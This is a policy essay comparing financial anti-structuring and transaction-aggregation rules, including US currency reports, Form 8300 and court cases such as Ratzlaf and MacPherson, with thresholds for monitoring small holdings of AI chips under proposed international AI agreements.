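# Anti-structuring rules in financial reporting as a model for counting small caches of AI chips together

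## Why would anyone split AI chips into small caches?

Anti-structuring rules prohibit avoiding a reporting duty by breaking one large transaction into several small ones. They come from banking, where banks must report large cash transactions to the authorities. Many countries require banks to add related small transactions together before comparing the total with the limit, and the United States also makes it a crime to split cash to avoid a report. A similar problem arises with AI chips. Several researchers' proposals for international limits on AI would monitor only chip holdings above a stated size, so a holder could build up a large unmonitored total by keeping every stock below that size. No treaty on AI chips exists, so the comparison with banking rests on draft texts, export-control law and the treatment of other regulated goods.

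### Why count chips at all

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for training and running AI models. Training adjusts a model's many numerical settings step by step to improve its outputs. Nearly all of this work is arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. An accelerator performs enormous numbers of these in parallel. The best-known accelerators are the graphics processors that NVIDIA sells to data centres; Google designs its own, the TPU.

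Developers of the most advanced models use thousands of accelerators for months, and that scale gives governments something to count. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, that governments can track chips less intrusively than the other ingredients of AI. High electricity use can have many other causes, and algorithms and data take up very little space. They add that states may refuse limits they cannot check, because a state that holds back its own AI development while a rival secretly continues puts itself at a disadvantage.

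The reasons for such limits vary. Baker and colleagues worry about AI systems that make weapons of mass destruction easier to build or that escape human control, and the rules they discuss include safety tests before a model's release. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further, drafting a treaty under which the United States and China would lead other states in halting progress towards AI far beyond human ability. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards such AI as a threat to human survival.

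Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit computation instead. Their draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros) and requires prior approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much computation to train. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. Their draft is still the most useful text on small holdings, because it sets an exact threshold below which chips may go unmonitored and explains the reasoning for it.

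### The sixteen-chip line

Chips differ in speed, so a limit needs a common unit. The H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100, an accelerator that performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A chip a third as fast counts as a third of an H100-equivalent.

Scher and colleagues set the threshold in their definition of a "covered chip cluster", a set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s have. Chips count as one networked cluster if they are in the same place, if fast data links connect them, or if they work together on a task over a network. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building are therefore a covered cluster, but two are not, because they contain exactly 16 chips.

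Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under the treaty, an owner may keep that many in an undeclared location. If the owner adds a seventeenth, the chips must sit in a facility that the state has declared to an international technical body, where inspectors can reach them, and the state must list them in a register that it updates at least every 90 days. This limit gives anyone just above it a reason to get back under. The owner may only want to avoid the cost and the inspections, or may plan to train a model that the treaty forbids.

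The number 16 follows from the training limits. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Scher and colleagues assume that a developer would use 8-bit numbers and run the chips at half their theoretical speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips then perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, and reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. Someone with a single small cache could therefore reach the monitored band in about a week, which the draft tolerates, but would need two years to reach the banned range.

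A lower threshold would close off the first possibility too, but it could affect more ordinary people. Very few individuals own more than 16 H100s, and a few old game consoles don't add up to that much computing power. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because each step down makes the rule less enforceable. They expect that authorities could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000 without much trouble. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. They also mention 8 as a possible later value and describe the draft's numbers as best guesses that need further study.

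Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, the line would have to fall from 16 chips to roughly one within two and a half years to give the same protection. This is one reason the draft also restricts AI research, and the choice of 16 depends on those restrictions holding.

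### What a per-site threshold misses

A holder could keep 16 H100-equivalents at each of 1,000 sites without any site crossing the threshold. The total would be 16,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $500 million at 2025 prices. On the same assumptions as before, that many chips in one building would take less than 18 hours to finish the run that takes a single cache two years.

Chips scattered over 1,000 places cannot match that, because chips that train one model together must keep exchanging results, and ordinary connections are slow. But in a modelling study, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) found that a developer could exceed proposed training limits, at extra cost, by pooling sites that are each below the threshold. Rahman, who works at the same institute as Scher, compares this to financial structuring, which is similar in that each piece looks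 harmless on its own.

The draft treaty's definition covers chips that work together over a network, wherever they are, and another clause bars states from breaking up clusters to avoid its limit. A thousand linked caches would therefore violate the agreement. But an inspector visiting one of them would see sixteen chips and an internet connection, much as in a small company or a university laboratory. On the spot, the inspector can apply only a per-site threshold, which applies to each location separately.

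An aggregate threshold applies to the sum of everything that one holder has. Baker and colleagues define their subject in this way. They call a stock of chips "large-scale" if it has the computing power of thousands of high-end chips, even when the chips are spread over many locations, provided that a single entity controls them. The difference shows up as soon as the same 16,000 H100-equivalents change their arrangement:

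| Arrangement | Per-site threshold of 16 | Aggregate threshold of a few thousand per holder |
|---|---|---|
| One site, one holder | Above | Above |
| 1,000 sites, one holder | Every site below | Above |
| 1,000 sites, 1,000 unrelated holders | Every site below | Every holder below |

An aggregate threshold counts all the chips a holder controls, so the holder gains nothing by spreading them across more rooms. Spreading them among more owners, at least on paper, might still help, so the threshold's effectiveness depends on what "control" means and who can establish it. Anyone who can count the chips in a room can apply a per-site threshold, but an authority applying an aggregate threshold must also know who controls the chips in each room.

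Baker and colleagues' definition falls short of a finished counting rule. They admit that it is unusual to call dispersed chips one cluster and say they do so for brevity. Their threshold is also far higher than 16, so a holder could keep several hundred chips without reaching it. They set it high on purpose, because checks on small-scale use would mean prying into weaker machines and even consumer hardware, and methods that rely on sampling and approximation may not be able to tell a small violation from statistical noise. They recognize that small violations can add up, for instance when a cheat combines some undeclared work in a declared data centre with some hidden chips elsewhere. To leave a margin for this, they suggest setting the threshold for each separate check at, say, half of the total that matters.

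### How small a site can inspectors find?

Splitting up chips would matter little if inspectors could find every site and add up the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), an analysis from the Existential Risk Observatory, examines how detection weakens as facilities shrink. A data centre can be recognised from above by its cooling equipment, and an electricity company can recognise it by a high load that hardly varies between day and night. Both signs are weaker at smaller sites.

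| Size in H100-equivalents | Power draw | Cooling equipment | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very little else of the same floor area |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | Any building with packaged air conditioning, as 43 per cent of US commercial buildings have |

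Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can still find most facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, chiefly by satellite, and that detection gets much harder below that size. Part of the evidence is a test in which software for identifying data centres in satellite images recognised every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all those below, the largest of which drew 3.2 MW. Smaller facilities are also harder to find because there are many more sites to search. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, while 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW, and millions of commercial customers have loads of around 0.1 MW.

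These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Sales records and informants can reveal some of what satellites miss, but many chips have no known owner.

The figure of 10,000 is uncertain because, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, it rests on a single piece of open research. That research can show that detection works at that size, but not that it fails at every smaller size. More effort might lower the limit, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods. Koopmanschap and Barten also describe concealment as under-investigated, and they leave out legal and commercial obstacles, which could stop an inspector before physical limits do. Still, Scher and colleagues arrive at a similar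 figure for what intelligence services can probably locate, and a cache of 16 is more than 600 times smaller. Its chips draw about 11 kilowatts, so even with much better satellite methods it would look like any other room with a busy air conditioner.

More lenient proposals have the same problem. The thresholds that Koopmanschap and Barten collected include a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues that would start licensing at 10^17 operations a second, and one by Anthony Aguirre that would start at 10^18. At the H100's 16-bit speed, these are roughly 100 and 1,000 H100-equivalents, both well within the range where searching from outside works badly. The outright caps in the same two plans are about 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, which satellites can mostly detect. A holder can therefore split a stock large enough for inspectors to find into caches small enough for them to miss, without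 giving up any chips.

Better searching would not settle the matter, because the draft treaty allows a cache of 16. An inspector who finds one has not found a violation. Any wrongdoing would lie in the total that one holder has built up, or in the reason for splitting it up.

Financial law has separate rules for the total sum and for the reason someone split it. An aggregation rule specifies which transactions a bank must add together before comparing them with a threshold, whatever the customer's purpose. A structuring offence punishes people who split a sum to avoid a report, even if the money is lawful, but the prosecutor must prove that purpose.

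## How does financial reporting add small transactions together?

In the United States, a bank must file a currency transaction report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, whenever a customer deposits, withdraws or exchanges more than $10,000 in cash. The report identifies both the person who handled the cash and the person they acted for. If this were the only rule, a customer with $18,000 could avoid a report by making two deposits of $9,000, just as a holder of 32 H100s could keep 16 at each of two addresses. An aggregation rule closes much of this gap for cash.

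### One bank, one customer, one day

The American rule, eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, counts all of a bank's domestic branches as one institution, together with any office that keeps their records. Deposits of $6,000 at one branch and $5,000 at another therefore count as $11,000 at a single bank. A per-site threshold for chips instead counts each site separately, as if each branch were its own bank. The banking rule doesn't combine deposits at different banks, so if someone deposits $6,000 at one bank and $5,000 at another, neither has a total to report.

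A bank counts separate cash transactions it handles as one if they total more than $10,000 in one business day and the bank knows that they were made by or for the same person. Deposits and withdrawals have separate totals, so a customer who deposits $6,000 and withdraws $5,000 stays below the threshold.

Whether a bank must report the total doesn't depend on why the customer made separate deposits. A shopkeeper who deposits the morning's cash at noon and the afternoon's at four, $12,000 in all, triggers the same report as a drug dealer who splits up a bag of cash. The customer's purpose matters only for the separate crime of splitting transactions to avoid a report.

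Most of the difficulty is in deciding what a bank "knows". Under FinCEN's ruling *How should a financial institution complete a CTR* (1992), a bank knows whatever a partner, director, officer or employee knows, and whatever its existing systems, automated or manual, allow it to add up. One teller's memory can be enough. In one example from the ruling, a man deposits $7,000 and returns later that day to the same teller with $5,000 for a different account, and the teller realises that the deposits total $12,000 and fills in the report. In another, an internal auditor reads the previous day's cash list and finds five deposits to a department store's account, made at three offices and totalling $25,000, which was above the limit for that account. The bank must then file, even if no teller noticed.

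Read literally, the reference to existing systems means that a bank with poor records owes fewer reports because it knows less. Adding up deposits afterward also leaves information out of the report. None of the store's five deposits was large enough for a teller to ask who was making it. In 1992, FinCEN said the bank should make a reasonable effort to find the missing names, for instance by telephoning the store, and if that failed, should tick a box and file anyway. The bank still had to give the number of transactions and the postal codes of the branches, so the authorities would learn the total and the places even if they did not learn who had carried the cash.

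Financial institutions add cash transactions together only within a single business day. For every institution except a casino, that means a calendar day, according to the instructions for FinCEN's *Bank Secrecy Act Currency Transaction Report (BSA-CTR)*. Cash that arrives at night, over a weekend or on a holiday counts towards the next business day, so a deposit left in the night safe on Saturday is added to one made on Monday. But a customer could deposit $10,000 on each of five weekdays, $50,000 in all, and the aggregation rule would not require a report.

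The FFIEC, the joint council of US bank examiners, gives a milder example in *Appendix G* of its manual, where a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and another $9,900 on Wednesday. It tells banks to check the account's history rather than assume the customer is splitting a sum. If a bank has reason to suspect that the customer is trying to evade the rules, it must file a suspicious activity report, which depends on a judgement about the customer rather than on the total deposited.

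The amount a customer can deposit each day without triggering a currency transaction report may soon rise. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that his department was working on higher thresholds that would take into account how long a bank has known its customer, as PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* reported. A Senate bill, the STREAMLINE Act, would raise the threshold to $30,000, according to McGuireWoods' *Reducing BSA Compliance Obligations* (2025). A customer could then deposit $150,000 over five weekdays without triggering a currency transaction report.

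### When two companies count as one customer

A sum can also be spread over several names. The American rule covers some of these cases because it adds together transactions made by or for the same person. In *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), FinCEN gives the example of a man who deposits $5,000 in his own account and, later the same day, $6,000 in his employer's. A bank that knows he made both deposits must report $11,000 and list both him and his employer as owners of the money.

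Deciding whether to add transactions together is harder when different employees deposit cash for different companies with the same owner. FinCEN presumes that separately incorporated businesses are separate persons, and a common owner alone does not overturn the presumption. The bank has to judge whether the companies operate independently, using what it learns in the ordinary course of business. Signs that they are not independent include the same staff working at the same address, one company's account repeatedly paying another's expenses, and company accounts paying the owner's personal bills. FinCEN offers no formula for weighing these signs, so two banks could reach different conclusions about the same pair of companies.

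The guidance grew out of an earlier FinCEN ruling, *Currency Transaction Reporting* (2001), about a man who was the main owner of three businesses that sold and serviced cash machines. Each business had its own tax number and bank account, and different employees withdrew cash for each. But when one account ran short, the bank took money from the others, and the businesses paid all their employees from a single account. FinCEN concluded that the bank should add the withdrawals together. The common owner was relevant, but the mixing of money showed that the businesses were not separate.

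Once a bank decides that companies are not independent, it adds their transactions together from then on. In FinCEN's 2012 example, two companies share an owner and an address and continually mix their funds. An employee of Company A deposits $6,000 and an employee of Company B deposits $5,000 on the same day, so the bank reports $11,000. If the bank had found the companies independent, it should not have combined the deposits.

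FinCEN's presumption that companies with the same owner are separate burdens honest owners less than a test of ownership alone would. Someone who owns a laundry and a restaurant, each with its own manager and accounts, doesn't set off a report whenever their combined takings for an ordinary day pass $10,000. But a determined owner can avoid aggregation by giving each company its own staff, premises and books, which someone with a lot of cash to deposit can usually afford. An owner of AI chips could likewise give each of several sister companies its own cache, and a rule copied from FinCEN's would start by presuming that the companies were separate.

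Banks must identify each person who owns 25 per cent or more of a company that opens an account, and one person with significant responsibility for running it. Banks check these people's identities, but as National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* (2026) explains, they may take the customer's word about who owns the company unless they learn something that casts doubt on it. If five partners each owned 20 per cent, the bank would not have to identify any of them as owners, but it would still have the name of one person who runs the company.

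### When the cash goes to a shop

US businesses such as car dealers, jewellers and travel agents must also report cash receipts of more than $10,000. They have 15 days to file Form 8300 with the tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and with FinCEN. Under IRS's *Instructions for Form 8300* (2023), payments from the same payer, or the payer's agent, within 24 hours are always related. Payments further apart are related if the business knows, or has reason to know, that they form part of a connected series. This standard is stricter than the one for banks, because a business that ignores an obvious connection is still responsible.

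The IRS gives examples of both links in its reference guide to the form. A man buys a motorcycle for $9,000 in cash at 10 a.m. and another at the same price that afternoon. The IRS treats the two sales as one, and would do so even if the second took place early the next morning, because the limit is 24 hours rather than a calendar day. A travel agent's client pays $8,000 for a trip and, two days later, $3,000 to add another person. The payments are more than 24 hours apart, but they are for the same trip, so the agent must report $11,000. A customer buys a vehicle for $9,000 and spends $1,500 on accessories over the following months. The seller doesn't have to report these payments if the accessories were not part of the original contract.

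Businesses add up instalments over a much longer period. A business totals the payments on one purchase, or on related ones, for up to 12 months, reports when the total passes $10,000, and then starts a new count. In the IRS's example, a customer pays $11,000 on 10 January, which the business must report by 25 January, followed by $4,000 in February, $5,000 in March and $6,000 in May. The May payment brings the new count to $15,000, so the business must file a second report. Under the banks' daily rule, none of the three later payments would have led to a report.

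For Form 8300, each branch of a business is normally a separate recipient. Branches count together only if the one that receives the cash, or a central office linking them, knows or has reason to know who is paying at the others. The same chain of dealers could be one recipient or several, depending on how it keeps its records, whereas a bank's branches always count as one institution.

Form 8300 also covers payments split between cash and near-substitutes for cash. When someone buys a durable item such as a car, the dealer must treat a cashier's cheque (one that the bank itself guarantees) as cash if its face value is $10,000 or less. A buyer who pays for a $12,000 car with $6,000 in notes and a $6,000 cashier's cheque triggers a report. A single $12,000 cheque does not, because a bank that sold it for cash would already have filed its own currency transaction report, which it would not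 have to do for a single $6,000 cheque.

### How other countries link payments

Canada adds cash payments together over 24 hours instead of the American business day. According to *Large Cash Transactions*, an undated summary of the Canadian rule, a business must report C$10,000 or more in cash, and it combines payments within a rolling 24-hour period if it knows that the same client made them. Under India's 2005 anti-money-laundering rules, banks report cash transactions above one million rupees, and any series of smaller, closely connected transactions that together exceed that amount within a month.

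In Europe the count usually leads to a check on the customer's identity, known as customer due diligence. Regulation (EU) 2024/1624 requires full checks on one-off transactions of €10,000 or more, whether the customer makes a single payment or several "linked transactions". Transactions are linked if, over a period of time, they have a similar origin, destination and purpose, or share other relevant features. Account holders were checked when they opened their accounts, so adding up transactions matters most for customers without an account, such as a traveller who visits a currency exchange several times. The UK's Money Laundering Regulations 2017 are similar. Their general threshold was €15,000 when they were laid before Parliament, and they add operations together if they appear to be linked.

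| Rule | Threshold | Time window | What links the payments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banks | More than $10,000 | One business day | The bank knows that the same person made them or that they were for the same person | Report |
| US businesses paid in cash | More than $10,000 | 24 hours, or up to 12 months for connected payments | Same payer, or a known or obvious connection | Report |
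| Canada | C$10,000 or more | 24 hours | The business knows that the client is the same | Report |
| India | More than 1 million rupees | One month | Close connection between the payments | Report |
| EU | €10,000 or more in general | Left to technical standards | Similar origin, destination and purpose, or other shared features | Identity checks |
| UK (2017 text) | €15,000 or more in general | None fixed | The operations appear to be linked | Identity checks |

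The EU's definition is too loose for a bank's software to apply directly. EU lawmakers left the details to a new EU body, the Authority for Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism (AMLA). According to AMLA's *Consultation Paper on Criteria and Thresholds* (2026), its task is to write criteria for linked transactions and name the high-risk businesses and transactions that should have a lower threshold. Many firms have so far used their own methods to decide what to add together, and these vary a good deal. According to National Law Review's *EU Anti-Money Laundering Authority Finalises Three Technical Standards on AML/CFT Requirements* (2026), firms will probably have to rebuild some of their monitoring systems.

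AMLA announced on 1 October 2026 that it had finalised the standard. The European Commission must still adopt it, and it should apply six months after it enters into force. The regulation itself applies from 10 July 2027 (Schoonewille 2026, *AMLR Ahead*). Europe has put the general idea in the regulation and the exact criteria in the standard, which makes the criteria easier to revise but has left firms without a common method in the meantime.

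### Lowering the threshold in one place

US law also lets FinCEN lower the threshold for a limited area and time through a geographic targeting order. FinCEN's director must find reasonable grounds to think that extra records and reports are needed to carry out the Bank Secrecy Act, the law behind the currency transaction report, or to prevent evasion of it. An order expires after 180 days unless FinCEN renews it.

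Since March 2025 FinCEN has issued a series of geographic targeting orders along the southwest border, aimed at the cash of Mexico-based drug cartels. They apply to money services businesses, such as cheque cashers, currency exchangers and money transmitters. The first order set a reporting threshold of $200 in 30 ZIP codes, and FinCEN raised the threshold to $1,000 that September. The March 2026 order extended the area to parts of Arizona, California, New Mexico and Texas, and ran until 2 September (Money Laundering News, *FinCEN Issues Expanded Southwest Border Geographic Targeting Order*, 2026).

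FinCEN renewed it the next day. The current *Geographic Targeting Order Imposing Recordkeeping and Reporting Requirements* (2026) keeps the $1,000 threshold until 1 March 2027 but covers only listed ZIP codes in three counties in New Mexico and five in Texas. Some Texas businesses are exempt for now because a court has barred the government from applying the original order to them. All other covered businesses must check the customer's identity before completing a cash transaction of $1,000 to $10,000, and must report it within 30 days. FinCEN warns that its filing system may flag the amount as below $10,000, and tells businesses to submit the report anyway.

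The order applies to each transaction of $1,000 or more and doesn't add up smaller ones. It doesn't cover five payments of $900 on the same day, and neither does the general aggregation rule, because they total only $4,500. FinCEN encourages businesses to report transactions that customers seem to have arranged to evade the $1,000 threshold, and splitting transactions to evade these orders is a crime. Customers can also drive to the next ZIP code or use a bank, where the ordinary threshold still applies. A lower chip threshold in one region would have a similar weakness, because a small cache could be moved elsewhere in a van.

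### Five deposits under three rules

Suppose one woman owns two companies, A and B. Over eight days, different employees deposit a total of $27,000 in cash into the companies' accounts at a single bank, using two of its branches.

| When | Branch | Company | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 3 p.m. | North | A | $6,000 |
| Monday, 4 p.m. | South | B | $5,000 |
| Tuesday, 10 a.m. | North | A | $5,500 |
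| Saturday, 11 a.m. | South | B | $6,000 |
| Following Monday, 9 a.m. | North | B | $4,500 |

No deposit exceeds $10,000. Under the American banking rule, using two branches makes no difference. Saturday's cash counts towards the following Monday, so Company B has paid in $10,500 on one business day, and the bank must report it if its staff or systems link the two deposits. On the first Monday, if the companies are independent, A's $6,000 and B's $5,000 remain separate and neither needs a report. If the bank has found that the companies share staff and pay each other's bills, the two deposits total $11,000 and it files a second report. Tuesday's $5,500 goes unreported either way, because it is the only deposit that day.

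Canada's rule gives a different answer, taking the sums as Canadian dollars. Company A's Monday and Tuesday deposits are 19 hours apart, so a rolling 24-hour window combines them into $11,500, which the bank must report. If the bank treats the two companies as one client, B's first deposit, made within the same 24 hours, brings the total to $16,500. The Saturday and Monday deposits are 46 hours apart, so they are not combined. If the bank instead used a fixed window from midnight to midnight, A's two deposits would fall on different days and would not be combined either.

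Form 8300 doesn't apply to bank deposits, so in the third case the same five payments go to a boat dealer, with showrooms in place of the branches. If the companies are independent and each payment is for something different, only A's two payments, made within 24 hours at the same showroom, are related, and the dealer reports $11,500. If instead all five are instalments on one $27,000 boat for the owner, and the dealer's central office sees every payment, the first Monday's $11,000 requires a report within 15 days. The other three payments arrive before that deadline, so the dealer can put the whole $27,000 on one form.

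| Rule | Reported if the companies count separately | Reported if they count as one |
|---|---|---|
| US banks | $10,500 | $21,500 |
| Canada (rolling window) | $11,500 | $16,500 |
| Form 8300 | $11,500 (unrelated purchases) | $27,000 (one purchase) |

If the five payments went instead to a money transmitter in one of the ZIP codes under the border order, the transmitter would report each one separately because each is above $1,000. The owner's motive doesn't change any of these figures, but what the bank knows can. Under the American rule, the bank would report $21,500 instead of $10,500 if it found that the two companies are not really separate.

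## When is splitting a crime, and how is the purpose proved?

The woman with two companies committed a federal crime, called structuring, if she chose the amounts and days of her five deposits to keep the bank from filing a report. The same deposits are legal if her staff simply banked the takings as they came in. Congress set out the crime in section 5324 of title 31 of the US Code.

### What counts as structuring

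Section 5324 (*Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*) covers three kinds of conduct: causing a bank to miss a required report, causing it to file one with a material error or omission, and structuring a transaction with one or more banks. It also covers attempts and helping someone else to structure. In every case the person must act "for the purpose of evading" the reporting rules. Parallel provisions cover the reports that car dealers and other businesses file on Form 8300, and the declarations travellers make when carrying more than $10,000 across the border.

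The statute does not define structuring. A U.S. Treasury rule that took effect in February 1989 added a definition to the regulations, and each element of that definition is broader than the matching part of the aggregation rule for banks.

| Element | Structuring | Aggregation rule for banks |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Anyone acting alone, with others or on their behalf | The same person, or people acting for the same person |
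| How much | Any amount | More than $10,000 in total |
| Where | One or more financial institutions | One bank, with all its branches |
| When | One or more days | One business day |
| How | "In any manner", including a single transaction of $10,000 or less | Separate cash transactions, with deposits and withdrawals counted apart |
| Why | To evade the report | Irrelevant |

The aggregation rule groups deposits by date and bank. The definition of structuring has neither limit, so the customer's purpose has to connect the deposits instead. A rule for cash carried over the US border, published by eCFR, combines the two methods. A traveller must declare monetary instruments of more than $10,000 carried "at one time", which normally means on one calendar day. If the traveller spreads them over several days to evade the declaration, the period covers all of those days.

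A customer can therefore commit the crime even if the bank has filed every report it owes. FinCEN confirmed this in *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005) for a customer who deposits $9,900 on each of several days to avoid a report. If the bank has reason to suspect the customer's purpose, it must file a suspicious activity report once the transactions total $5,000. According to the *Overview* in an archived IRS manual, the definition of structuring was not meant to widen banks' ordinary reporting duty.

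The senators who worked on the bill intended one limit on "any amount." Their committee's report explained that someone who splits $2,000 into four transactions of $500 is not liable, because the full $2,000 would not have needed a report.

### How the offence began

Until 1986, American law required banks to report large cash transactions but did not expressly prohibit customers from keeping transactions small enough to avoid a report. Drug traffickers exploited this by sending couriers, nicknamed smurfs, from bank to bank with sums below the threshold. In the New York case *United States v. Nersesian*, a group used $117,000 in cash to buy more than a hundred $1,000 money orders at numerous banks within a month.

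Prosecutors charged such people under general laws against false statements and fraud on the government, and judges disagreed about whether those laws applied. The opinions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) describe the dispute. In 1983 an appeals court allowed the prosecution of a man who had turned about $185,200 into about 21 cashier's cheques, each for less than $10,000, under various names. In three cases in 1985 and 1986, appeals courts refused to treat structuring as a crime, or treated only limited forms of it as one.

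The Money Laundering Control Act of 1986 created section 5324, which made it a crime to split transactions to evade reporting requirements. The Senate committee's report gave the example of someone who turns $18,000 into two $9,000 cashier's cheques, at two banks or on two days. This person would be liable only if they did it with the specific intent that the banks not file reports.

### Must the customer know that splitting is illegal?

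Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino in October 1988 and had a week to pay. He returned with $100,000 in cash. A casino official told him that the casino would have to report a cash payment above $10,000, but could accept a cashier's cheque for any amount without a report. The casino then lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to nearby banks. The banks also had to report large cash transactions, so he bought cheques for $9,500 each at different banks and paid off $76,000 of his debt. At some banks he and his wife tried to buy one cheque each, but cancelled the purchases when they heard that the bank would have to file a report.

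Ratzlaf admitted that he had split the cash to avoid reports, but argued that he hadn't known this was a crime. The penalty clause at the time applied only to people who "willfully" broke the reporting laws. The trial judge had told the jury that prosecutors did not have to prove Ratzlaf knew he was breaking the law. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that ten of the eleven appeals courts to consider the question had sided with the government. The Supreme Court voted five to four to reverse Ratzlaf's conviction.

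Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, pointed out that section 5324 already required a purpose of evading the report. Since the word "willfully" had to add something, she read it as requiring knowledge that structuring was unlawful. She rejected the government's argument that splitting cash is so plainly wrong that anyone who does it must know. For example, a shop owner might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week instead of a larger sum once, hoping to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Others might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. People also split payments lawfully to avoid other rules. When the United States taxed cheques of $20 or more in the 1860s, a debtor could write two cheques for $10 and pay no tax.

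In his dissent, Justice Harry Blackmun answered that tax law is full of thresholds that people may plan around, whereas someone who evades a cash report deprives the government of all the information it was meant to get. He argued that a customer who knows about the report and splits a sum to avoid it has acted willfully in the ordinary legal sense. He predicted that the ruling would make prosecution difficult or impossible in most cases. Ginsburg replied that a jury could infer a defendant's knowledge of the law from the defendant's conduct.

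Each of them was partly right. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's archived manual page *Structuring*, prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because agents had not gathered evidence that the defendants knew structuring was illegal. People already convicted began filing large numbers of petitions. Yet prosecutors could still win under the new standard. In *United States v. Simon* (1996), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, upheld the conviction of a stockbroker who had made 14 cash deposits totalling more than $130,000 at eight bank branches in one week. The judges thought a jury could conclude from these efforts that he knew he was breaking the law. In 1988 the Treasury had proposed requiring banks to warn customers about section 5324, which might have made such knowledge easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal the next year.

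Congress removed the requirement in September 1994, eight months after the decision. It gave section 5324 its own penalty clause, without the word "willfully".

### What a prosecutor must prove now

According to the Second Circuit in *United States v. MacPherson* (2005), the prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant structured transactions, knew that banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and intended to evade that report. Ignorance of section 5324 is no longer a defence, but ignorance of the reporting rule still is.

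The defendant's reason for avoiding the report doesn't matter, and neither does the source of the money. Ginsburg's shop owner, who splits her takings to make an audit less likely, would be guilty today, and so would someone who splits cash to hide savings from a former spouse. In *United States v. Beidler*, a 1997 appeal that OpenJurist reproduces, the defendant admitted dividing cash to avoid a report, but said he feared small-town gossip and hadn't known this was illegal. Under current law, his admission would be nearly enough to convict him.

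The maximum sentence for structuring is five years in prison, a fine, or both. It rises to ten years, with twice the usual maximum fine, for someone who structures while breaking another federal law, or as part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months. The government can also seize the cash, sometimes without convicting anyone.

### Reading purpose from a pattern

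Unlike Ratzlaf and Beidler, defendants seldom admit their purpose. *MacPherson* is the leading example of how prosecutors prove it without an admission. William MacPherson, a New York police officer who also owned rental property, deposited $258,100 in cash into accounts at three Staten Island banks between September 2000 and January 2001. He made 32 deposits, none above $10,000 and 23 between $9,000 and $9,200. On six days he deposited $9,000 at each of the three banks. No bank received more than $10,000 from him in one day, so the aggregation rule never triggered a report.

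Prosecutors did not claim that the money came from crime. They suggested that MacPherson had withdrawn cash to keep it out of reach of a person who had sued him for $2.5 million after being injured at one of his properties. He settled the case for $27,000 in September 2000 and began making the deposits the same month.

There was no direct evidence that MacPherson knew about the reporting rule. The jury convicted him anyway, the trial judge set the verdict aside for lack of proof, and the appeals court restored it. The appeals court reasoned that MacPherson already had the money, so he was not simply depositing income as it came in. He had gone to a lot of trouble to keep each deposit small, and a jury could conclude that he did so to avoid reports. The court held that a pattern like this can be enough by itself. There was also supporting evidence, because his bank had filed reports on four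 large cash withdrawals he made in 1998 and 1999. The manager who handled one of them testified that she normally filled in the form with the customer sitting across the desk.

The same court refused to find such a pattern in *United States v. Taylor* (2016). A jury had convicted Dewey Taylor, a liquor store owner in Buffalo, of conspiring to distribute cocaine and of seven counts of structuring. Seven times over 20 months, he had taken more than $10,000 in cash to a bank and divided it into two or three deposits. He made each set of deposits with a single teller, usually seconds or minutes apart.

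Taylor's credit union had a policy of adding such deposits together and reporting the total. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he expected anything else, or that the credit union had failed to file the reports. In the same period he made 17 single deposits above $10,000, two of them for $10,100. The judges concluded that no reasonable jury could find an intent to evade from this evidence. They reversed the structuring convictions but upheld the drug conviction.

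The two cases differ mainly in what splitting the deposits could achieve. MacPherson's deposits escaped the aggregation rule, and avoiding a report was the obvious benefit of splitting them. The rule already covered Taylor's deposits, so he gained nothing by splitting them. An aggregation rule therefore helps prosecutors indirectly, because a customer who wants to escape it must take steps that are harder to explain innocently, such as visiting three banks in one day.

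*Taylor* also suggests that someone with a real cash business could weaken the evidence by making some large deposits openly and later pointing to them as proof of having nothing to hide. On appeal the government argued that Taylor's larger deposits might have come from the store and the split ones from drug sales, but it had never put this theory to the jury.

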